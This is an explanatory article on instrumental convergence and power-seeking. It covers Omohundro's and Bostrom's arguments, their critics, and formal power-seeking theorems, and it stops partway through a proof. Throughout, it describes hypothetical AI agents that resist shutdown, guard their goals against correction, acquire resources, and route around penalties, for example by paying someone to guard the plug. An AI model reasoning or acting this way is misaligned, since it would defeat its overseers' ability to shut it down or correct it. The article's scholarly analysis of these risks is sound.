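# Which Systems Instrumental Convergence Applies To, and Whether Interpretability or Predictability Removes the Concern

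## What instrumental convergence says and what is in dispute

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation, preserving their goals and gaining resources. Researchers discuss it mostly in relation to artificial intelligence, where it underlies much of the worry that a machine with a harmless purpose could act harmfully.

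The standard example is a chess robot. It comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a workshop talk that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008. Omohundro argued that even chess robots could do harm. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so if its goal is to play chess, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) adds that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but that very smart people still dispute it.

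### Goals and means

Playing chess is the robot's final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the example of someone who donates to a charity for the poor. The donor's final goal is that people live better, and donating is instrumental, so the donor would stop giving on learning that the money did no good. Likewise, if an exact copy of the robot's program were about to take over its games on another machine, the robot would lose most of its reason to protect the old one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) says that software agents in general can switch bodies or duplicate themselves, so the survival of one particular machine need not be an important instrumental goal for them.

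A convergent instrumental goal is one that is useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Getting money is an example, because money helps with nearly anything a person might want. Many instrumental goals are narrower, such as filling a cup of water, which helps with thirst and little else.

Bostrom, the philosopher who named the thesis, made two claims in stating it. Some means are useful for a wide range of goals, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that a means can be useful to an agent who still declines to use it. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of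 law. Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that many agents would pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the argument that AI threatens human existence needs this stronger claim. People who agree that power is useful to almost any agent can therefore still disagree about whether many agents would pursue it, and whether they would do so to that degree.

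### Utility, policies and intelligence

More careful versions of the chess argument use terms from economics. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives his robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players.

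Suppose, to put figures on it, that the robot's utility is simply the number of games it wins from now on, and that an operator is reaching for the plug. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games, so the expected utility of doing nothing is 0. If it rolls out of reach, there is a 90 per cent chance that it stays on and wins 100 more games, and a 10 per cent chance that the operator catches it and it wins none:

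Expected utility of rolling away = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected utility rolls away. It would do so even if its chance of escape were one in a hundred, since the expected utility would be 1, compared with 0 for staying. A different utility function could reverse the result. If the function subtracted 200 points for obstructing an operator, whether or not the robot escaped, rolling away would have an expected utility of 90 − 200 = −110, and the robot would stay. The simple chess function has no such penalty, and Omohundro notes that it doesn't give a negative weight even to murder.

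A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it can meet. The robot's policy covers its reply to every chess position and also its reaction to a hand on the plug. An agent that maximises expected utility works out its policy from its beliefs about what its actions will lead to and its utility function, which ranks outcomes. Other systems have a policy that isn't derived this way. A vending machine, for example, drops a can whenever someone pays, without comparing futures with and without the can. Researchers call a system goal-directed when it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about, and changes them when those outcomes would change. It is hard to tell whether a given system meets that description.

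Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which need not include wisdom or decency. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that actually giving a machine a chosen goal could be difficult.

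If the orthogonality thesis is true, people can infer very little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, but they can still guess at some of the means it will use if instrumental convergence is also true. Bostrom introduced instrumental convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do, and the only one that doesn't require knowing who built the agent or what its final goals are.

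### Written rules and learned rules

Omohundro's robot has an explicit utility function, which real systems often lack. In a hand-written program, people write the decision rule. The programmer of a traditional chess engine specifies how to list the legal moves, how far ahead to look and how to score the resulting positions (nine points for a queen, say, and one for a pawn). The engine then plays the move with the best score. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. People write the training procedure, and the network learns its decision rule through training. The weights usually start out random. The procedure gives the network an example, measures how far the output falls short of what the trainers asked for, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. It repeats this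 with an enormous number of examples. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the strategies a language model learns as inscrutable to its developers when they first appear.

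A traditional chess engine's scoring rule is written in its code, but a trained network has no equivalent line that states what it maximises. If the network has a goal at all, the goal was learned in training and is encoded somewhere among billions of weights, and it may not be the one the developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists two ways this mismatch can happen. In goal misspecification, the developers state an objective that is only an imperfect proxy for what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data.

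### Which systems the thesis covers

One dispute is whether instrumental convergence applies to every capable system, only to systems that pursue goals, or only to some systems that pursue goals.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, and said it did not matter to him whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Eight years later he extended it to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He recognised a few exceptions, which he called "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. He had defined an intelligent system in the talk as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal, so his argument assumes that the system pursues goals. A reader who defines intelligence as good performance on hard tasks, without reference to goals, will think he is claiming much more than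 he is.

Recent papers tend to make the condition explicit. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the thesis is that a smart system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active if staying active helps it complete that goal, not that every AI system will protect itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats the thesis as conditional, saying that capability and goal-directedness together may make such behaviour useful to a system under some conditions. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models on tasks with checkable answers.

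On this reading, the answer depends largely on which systems have goals, and people disagree about whether even a chess program does. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that the goals belong to the programmers. Even if the program is said to have a goal, the post argues, that goal has meaning only inside the search space the programmers defined, which contains the positions and moves of chess but not actions such as guarding a power cable. The post grants that an algorithm whose search space included actions beyond the board could be expected to find the tactics that worried Omohundro. It also holds that it makes no difference whether the program uses hand-written rules or a neural network. Omohundro also thought the architecture made no difference, but he had reached the opposite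 conclusion about the program's behavior.

Other critics accept that a system has goals but doubt that this is enough for instrumental convergence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the usual scenarios for picturing an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. It argues that truly intelligent agents would be flexible and opportunistic and would hold several values at once. Thorstad's bank example is similar, since an agent that cares about several things may reject a useful means to one of them because it would harm the others. He also mentions, but does not press, the doubt that AI systems are well described as having and optimising goals at all.

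### Whether reading or predicting a system is a remedy

The other dispute is about whether, for a system to which the thesis does apply, the concern goes away if people can read its internal workings or predict its behaviour.

Part of the concern rests on ignorance. Thorstad's summary of the case for worry, which he goes on to criticise, includes the difficulty of detecting bad goals, since advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with such goals may have an incentive to hide them. OpenAI says one purpose of its research into how networks work is to give early warning of unsafe behaviour. People who put their hopes in such research think of the danger as a kind of surprise that enough knowledge would prevent. Doubters point out that an engineer who can read the chess robot's utility function understands why it rolls away from the plug, but it rolls away regardless. The hopeful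 side can reply that an engineer who had read the function earlier would have changed it.

Reading or predicting a system can involve four different properties. A system is transparent if its internal workings are open to inspection, whether or not anyone understands them. It is interpretable if people can explain its behaviour from those workings. It is predictable if people can anticipate the results that matter, such as success or harm, with or without looking inside. It is fully analysable if a feasible analysis can answer every relevant question about its behaviour.

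A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A large neural network becomes transparent, in this sense, when its developer publishes the code and weights, but that may not make it any easier to understand. Interpretability takes further work. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, and in one of them they traced how the model selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text in Python code. A handful of connections store which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. The researchers found that these connections could still do the task after the rest of the network was removed, and that the model failed without them. Large parts of the computation in the same models remain unexplained.

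Prediction is possible without any of this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so passengers can judge fairly well when to trust it from a simple curve relating bends to success. The curve can be drawn from a record of trips, without any information about how the car works. For two of the other systems, any pattern is much more complicated, if it exists at all. The paper also describes full verification, in which every journey would have to succeed, as no longer feasible for many AI systems, and proposes estimating where a system is likely to do well instead.

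Full analysis is the most demanding of the four. A program for noughts and crosses meets the standard because a computer can run through every possible position. Chess has far too many positions to check, so a chess engine doesn't meet the standard even if its code is open and its scoring rule is easy to explain.

Usage of these terms varies outside this debate. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) puts explainability, predictability and transparency under separate headings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "algorithmic transparency" to cover much more than the weights, including the training data and what a system would have decided in other circumstances.

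Bostrom offered instrumental convergence as an aid to prediction, but warned that it does not make an agent's behaviour easy to foresee. An observer might correctly expect a superintelligent agent to gather resources but have no idea how it would do so, since it could come up with plans that no human had thought of.

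## Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments

Omohundro and Bostrom arrived at similar lists of convergent instrumental goals. Omohundro started from the physical resources that every machine uses, while Bostrom started from what would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal and attached more conditions to his conclusions.

### Omohundro's drives

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro gives a longer version of the argument than in his workshop talk about chess robots six months later. Its steps are roughly these:

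1. A sufficiently advanced AI system has goals and takes the actions it expects to serve them best. (Omohundro thought that self-improvement would turn any such system into a maximiser of expected utility.)
2. Everything a system does, including computation, uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work.
3. For almost any goal, a system with more of these resources can achieve more.
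4. A system will therefore achieve more if it uses its resources efficiently, stays in operation, acquires further resources and finds new ways to serve its goal.
5. So almost any such system will do these things, unless its goals explicitly contradict them.

These tendencies, which Omohundro called drives, are efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. An efficiency improvement uses resources once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the chess robot should speed up its search for good moves as early as it can. Efficiency also affects how a system divides its existing resources. Omohundro compared this to designing a human body. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, until a little extra space for either organ would help the body equally.

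The self-preservation drive arises because futures in which the system no longer runs have low utility. It gives the system a reason to copy itself and to keep backups in different places. In 2013 Omohundro added that a system with copies would usually still protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of its copies' commitment.

Omohundro attributed most of the frightening scenarios to the drive to acquire resources. His hypothetical chess robot could use more computers, and money for chess books and tutors. Since most resources are in space, it might eventually have a reason to build a spaceship. He worried less about creativity, the drive to find new ways to increase utility, which he thought could even lead to music, love and poetry.

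The 2008 talk focused more on systems that change themselves. A better algorithm improves everything a system does afterwards, but a careless edit could alter its goals. A system therefore has a reason to study its own workings and state its goals clearly before it edits its code. It also has a reason to protect its utility function, because that function determines all its later choices. If someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers as well, the robot would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

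Omohundro allowed three exceptions to this last drive:

- A utility function can refer to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, its best move is to overwrite that function.
- If the function takes up a lot of storage, the system may delete parts that it never expects to use.
- In a conflict, a system may benefit from adding a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and showing its opponent the change. The threat then becomes believable and can deter an attack. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

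He thought that nobody would want to build the self-referring system and that the storage case was unlikely. His 2013 article adds cases of bargaining under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all these cases, the system changes its utility function because doing so scores higher under its current function.

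Omohundro thought that architecture didn't matter because self-improvement removes whatever wastes a system's resources, so very different systems end up making choices in the same way. This part of the argument applies only to systems that can improve themselves, which excludes a neural network with fixed weights and no access to its own code. Such a network could still have a reason to protect itself, but only if it already pursues goals and plans ahead.

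The exception in step 5 is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2007 Omohundro said that a system could have goals that contradict a drive, at an economic cost. But in 2008 he doubted that designers could stop self-improvement by giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code. The system would still have reason to want the improvement, so it might build a separate agent to run the improved program. Similarly, a chess robot penalized for rolling away from its operator might pay somebody to guard the plug.

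Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

### Bostrom's thesis and its conditions

Set out as numbered premises, Bostrom's argument is:

1. An agent has a final goal and is good at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
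2. For a wide range of goals and situations, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized".
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

Bostrom named five categories of instrumental goals, starting with self-preservation. An agent has reason to preserve itself if its final goal extends some way into the future, because it can then do more for that goal by continuing to exist. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the point with a robot that fetches coffee, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot needs to survive to fetch the coffee, but only until the coffee arrives. A goal with a broader scope makes survival useful for much longer.

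Bostrom's second category is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to work towards its present goal next year if it still has that goal then. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns. Bostrom's exceptions overlap with Omohundro's. An agent might drop part of its utility function to save storage, or adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others can trust it in a deal. It might also want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or change its goals because others have preferences about them.

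*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the basic reason for keeping goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. By then she no longer has the goal, so according to the paper she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows her choice will prevent it.

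The critic's reply works for the agents Omohundro had in mind, which judge the future by their present utility function. An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have then might not mind its goals changing. One of the paper's authors said in the same discussion that it had a narrow target. The paper denies that instrumental rationality alone requires an AI system to keep its goals, but the system might keep them for other reasons.

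Cognitive enhancement, the third category, has many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and learning takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He expected an agent to value enhancement very highly in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

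Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. But the agent also has to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it with what it already has. Bostrom noted that handloom weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, even though the looms made textile production more efficient. He thought the case for perfecting technology was clearer for a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals, which he called a singleton. Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped if developing it took too many resources or the technology could threaten the singleton's stability.

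The same two conditions, advanced technology and weak rivals, matter most for resource acquisition. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into computers, backups or defences, which would serve almost any goal. It could also collect resources from space with little effort, because one successful self-copying probe could start the process. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it and plan better for it. Bostrom said that an agent without such technology may often find that expansion isn't worth the effort, as may an agent with equally powerful competitors. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything. He added that nobody yet fully understood how the possibility of rivals would affect a superintelligence's reasoning.

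A limited goal doesn't necessarily limit the demand for resources. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then check again. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and that another round of checks and repairs would raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent:

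Gain in expected utility = 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

The gain is tiny, but the agent keeps checking if doing so has no downside and no other action would do better. If each round had a downside of 0.001, the agent would lose 0.0001 overall and would stop. Bostrom includes this condition in his example when he says that the agent could go on acquiring resources if doing so had no relevant downside.

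The paperclip agent also shows that even a small benefit can satisfy premise 2, which requires only that something raise the chance of success. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether existing accounts, including those based on probability, can support the more alarming conclusions.

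### What the arguments assume about a system

Both arguments apply only to goal-directed systems that can model the effects of their actions, including the effects on their own future. Omohundro said that a system needs at least some of this ability to see why its goals need protecting, and Bostrom's first premise includes the ability.

The system must also be able to use the means in question. A robot with wheels can move away from an operator, but a program that can only output chess moves can't, even if doing so would help it achieve its goal. Bostrom adds the condition that the goal must last long enough for the means to help achieve it.

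If a system lacks one of these features, the two arguments give no reason to expect it to protect itself or gather resources, though it may be dangerous in other ways. But a system can acquire a missing feature later. For example, if someone connects a planning program to a bank account, the program can use money to pursue the same goal it had before.

### From what would help to what an agent will pursue

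Even an agent with all these features will not necessarily pursue whatever would help it achieve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway.

The value of having a billion dollars is only part of what an agent has to consider when deciding whether to try to get it. The agent also has to consider what the attempt would require, the chance of success, what happens if it fails and what else it could do. Gallow thinks that talk of "incentives" hides this difference between having something and trying to get it. When people say that an AI system will have an incentive to gain some resource, they may mean that the resource would be useful to it, or that pursuing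 the resource would be rational. It is easier to show that the resource would be useful, but predicting the system's behaviour requires showing that pursuing it would be rational.

In some of Gallow's examples, the supposed means doesn't help the agent achieve its goal at all. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the delivery. Another agent wants to push a particular button as often as it can, but each push changes its goal. If it refused to push the button, it would keep its goal but make no progress towards it. Gallow accepts that such cases don't refute the thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do. When he considers agents with randomly chosen desires, he finds some tendency to preserve those desires, but no tendency to pursue the other items on Bostrom's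 list.

People have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much lower costs than a human does. Getting rich might take a person most of a lifetime but a very capable machine only a few days. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

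This answer is more convincing for some drawbacks of seeking power than for others. If a machine has a strong aversion to deceiving people, becoming better at deception doesn't make deception more acceptable to it. But an agent that has no feelings about time and energy may still need them for its goal, and a more capable agent can use less of both and is less likely to fail. Bostrom's claim about easily obtained resources from space concerns practical drawbacks like these. So intelligence can plausibly reduce some of the drawbacks of seeking power for many different goals, but an agent may still object for other reasons.

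*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the inference from power being useful to agents pursuing it. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and argues that an agent that maximises expected utility may make some sacrifices or take some risks to get more of it. Most such agents would find absolute or nearly absolute power tempting, unless they expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many rivals, however, even the most powerful individuals can't expect to come close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence might then be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

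### How far an agent would go

Agents may pursue what is useful to them without going to catastrophic lengths. Thorstad's attitude to money, for example, fits Goal Pursuit but falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank. Very few people seek permanent control over humanity, and he argues that this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

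A machine's goals would have to be badly wrong for it to disempower people. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, because its goals would not be quite what people want, but we would not expect it to overthrow a government. Thorstad describes two much worse faults. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. Omohundro's chess robot has an extreme form of the first fault, because its utility function gives people no weight.

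Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the argument about self-preservation in the same way:

1. For many final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

He objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first if agents have several goals. Self-preservation may serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, and the agent's choice then depends on how much weight it gives each. This is why the chess robot with a 200-point penalty for obstructing its operator stayed put.

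Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk needs the stronger conclusion that agents would avoid shutdown even when their own actions were leading to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would greatly set back many final goals, so an agent with one of those goals might have a reason to accept shutdown.

Bostrom's examples mostly avoid this objection because each agent has only one goal, with no competing goals to restrain it. He warned that an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. Whether his argument applies to a real system therefore depends on what else the system values, and how strongly.

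Tarsney notes that an AI agent might dislike seeking power, whatever the benefits, but leaves a full treatment to later work. He suggests that people who know nothing about an agent's preferences should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. On balance, such agents might still lean towards power. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Thorstad doubts they will be, because developers train these systems in environments they have chosen reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

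## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal arguments into theorems. To do so, they had to define "agent", "power" and "most goals" precisely. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from their different definitions.

### Optimal agents and the shutdown switch

The best-known result is from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Some researchers had predicted that intelligent agents would seek power, while others thought this prediction attributed human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to work out what the mathematics alone implies.

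The power-seeking theorems use the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of systems through rewards). It has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher γ makes the agent more patient. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

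Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, Turner and colleagues imagine many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent would do from s under each, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

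Suppose a very patient agent can press a switch or walk through a door. The switch leads to a shutdown state, and the door leads to a choice of three other end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. The reward of each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The average of one such number is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The average of the highest of three is 3/4, so the position behind the door has a power of 3/4.

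The agent presses the switch only if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards, which happens a quarter of the time, so it avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. This equals the power of the position behind the door only because the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another distribution would change the power but not the probability. An impatient agent, with γ close to 0, would compare only the shutdown state and the spot just behind the door, so it would press the switch half the time.

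The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and a state behind the door gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most goals" by this kind of count. They start with any reward function, rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each action. An action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other.

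The power-seeking result has two main versions. One holds however patient the agent is, but requires that the options one action opens up include a copy of the options another action opens up, once the states are relabelled. The other version needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It implies that such agents tend not to settle in any particular state when they could settle in others. A robot might still idle in the middle of a room for a while. But a shutdown state has no exit, so an agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

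The theorem is not true by definition, even though power is defined as the ability to do well. Power is an average over goals, and an action can lead to a state with a higher average while being the better choice for fewer goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in a small environment with random rewards. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal only a third of the time, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal two-thirds of the time.

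The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, and conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove this. They did prove the reassuring result, by the same reasoning about options, that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options.

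### Dreamland

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that we can learn much from it about real machines. He imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which each state leads to every other and none leads out. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

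To fit the earlier example, we can simplify his network to nine separate end states in Dreamland. With the three behind the door, that makes twelve, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so three-quarters of agents choose Dreamland. The odds have reversed, even though a machine that counts sheep forever is about as harmless as one that is switched off.

Defenders of the argument can accept this result, but then designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Thorstad says a serious threat has to be durable, meaning that no simple fix removes it.

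Alternatively, defenders can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this reply, but thinks it abandons the counting that produced the original conclusion. If all nine dreams share one reward, the agent enters Dreamland only a quarter of the time, just as it pressed the switch only a quarter of the time. Without any change to the machine, the probability of entering Dreamland can therefore be 1/4 or 3/4, depending on how many separately valued states the modeller includes.

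The counting argument was supposed to work without an assumption about what agents are likely to want. Replying that goals usually concern differences between states outside Dreamland, rather than differences between dreams, adds such an assumption, though a plausible one.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so it is unclear why its behavior under shuffled rewards should matter. He thinks the most natural answer is that slightly different design or training could easily have given the agent the shuffled goals, so an agent that accepts shutdown would do so only by luck.

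Thorstad uses himself as an example. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but Thorstad doesn't think he came close to being that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes 24 possible arrangements, and in 18 of them he would prefer some crime to helping. Yet listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, an agent that can learn about morality and has reasonably good training may be far more likely to end up with some goals than with their rearrangements.

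Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, although some are likelier than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Their theorem is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from. Someone who knows how the agent was trained has to ask how strongly that training favoured the intended goals, which the theorem doesn't address.

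An agent could also avoid shutdown without seeking power in the catastrophic way that Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in the theorem's sense, since it would try to put itself in a good position to save them.

### A theorem about resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that deals with resources directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) explains and criticises it. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent adds up the utility it gets from each region and can move resources between them.

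Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and can extract resources from it without a net loss of resources. If those resources would raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but can lose only a limited amount of utility there, the same holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. For example, an agent that could lose at most 10 units of utility by ruining a region would exploit it for a net gain of 15 elsewhere.

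The theorem covers agents that maximise a sum of regional utilities, and it shows what follows if such an agent cares little about the region where people live. Thorstad objects that it gives no reason to expect an agent to care so little. The weight on each region is an input to the model. Designers could make the weight on the human region very large, and the agent would then prefer to move resources towards people. He also suggests that designers could limit how much utility an agent gets from any one source, or forbid certain trade-offs. These measures might be hard to build into a real system, but that would need a separate argument.

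### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Real trained systems rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still applies to them if they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

In their example, ghosts are chasing the video-game character Pac-Man through a maze. He can go left and die, or go right and reach one of two pieces of fruit. Suppose his utility function gives death 10, one fruit 5 and the other fruit 0, so he prefers to die. Swapping death's 10 with either fruit's number produces a utility function under which he survives. Of the six ways to arrange the three numbers, two lead to death and four to survival.

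The general theorem applies to any procedure that takes some setting and makes a choice. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function that developers use in training, or a number. Suppose that whenever a setting leads to outcome A, there are n ways to rearrange it that lead to outcome B instead, and that these rearrangements never produce the same setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The earlier theorem didn't give this multiple. In the example with the door, n is 3 because the shutdown state can swap rewards with any of three others, which matches the counts of 18 and 6.

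The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and kills Pac-Man only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and five of its six settings keep him alive. A procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random is also retargetable, and it keeps him alive two-thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure is not retargetable.

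This makes the theorem very broad, but also weaker than its title suggests. A random picker "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense simply because it reaches the larger set of outcomes more often. That is no reason to worry about it, since it wouldn't do anything to stop a person from switching it off. The conclusion is alarming only if the system also plans and overcomes obstacles, which retargetability alone doesn't guarantee.

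The tendency toward power-seeking also holds across settings. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since people can direct a useful general agent to many different tasks. If so, most of the reward functions developers could give such a method would produce agents that keep their options open, though the ones they actually use might be exceptions.

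### Trained agents

An agent may not learn the goal its developers intended, so Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers all the goals it could have learned. The paper defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

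They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The proof works roughly like this:

1. The agent never visited the new states in training, so swapping their rewards makes no difference to how well a goal fits its training.
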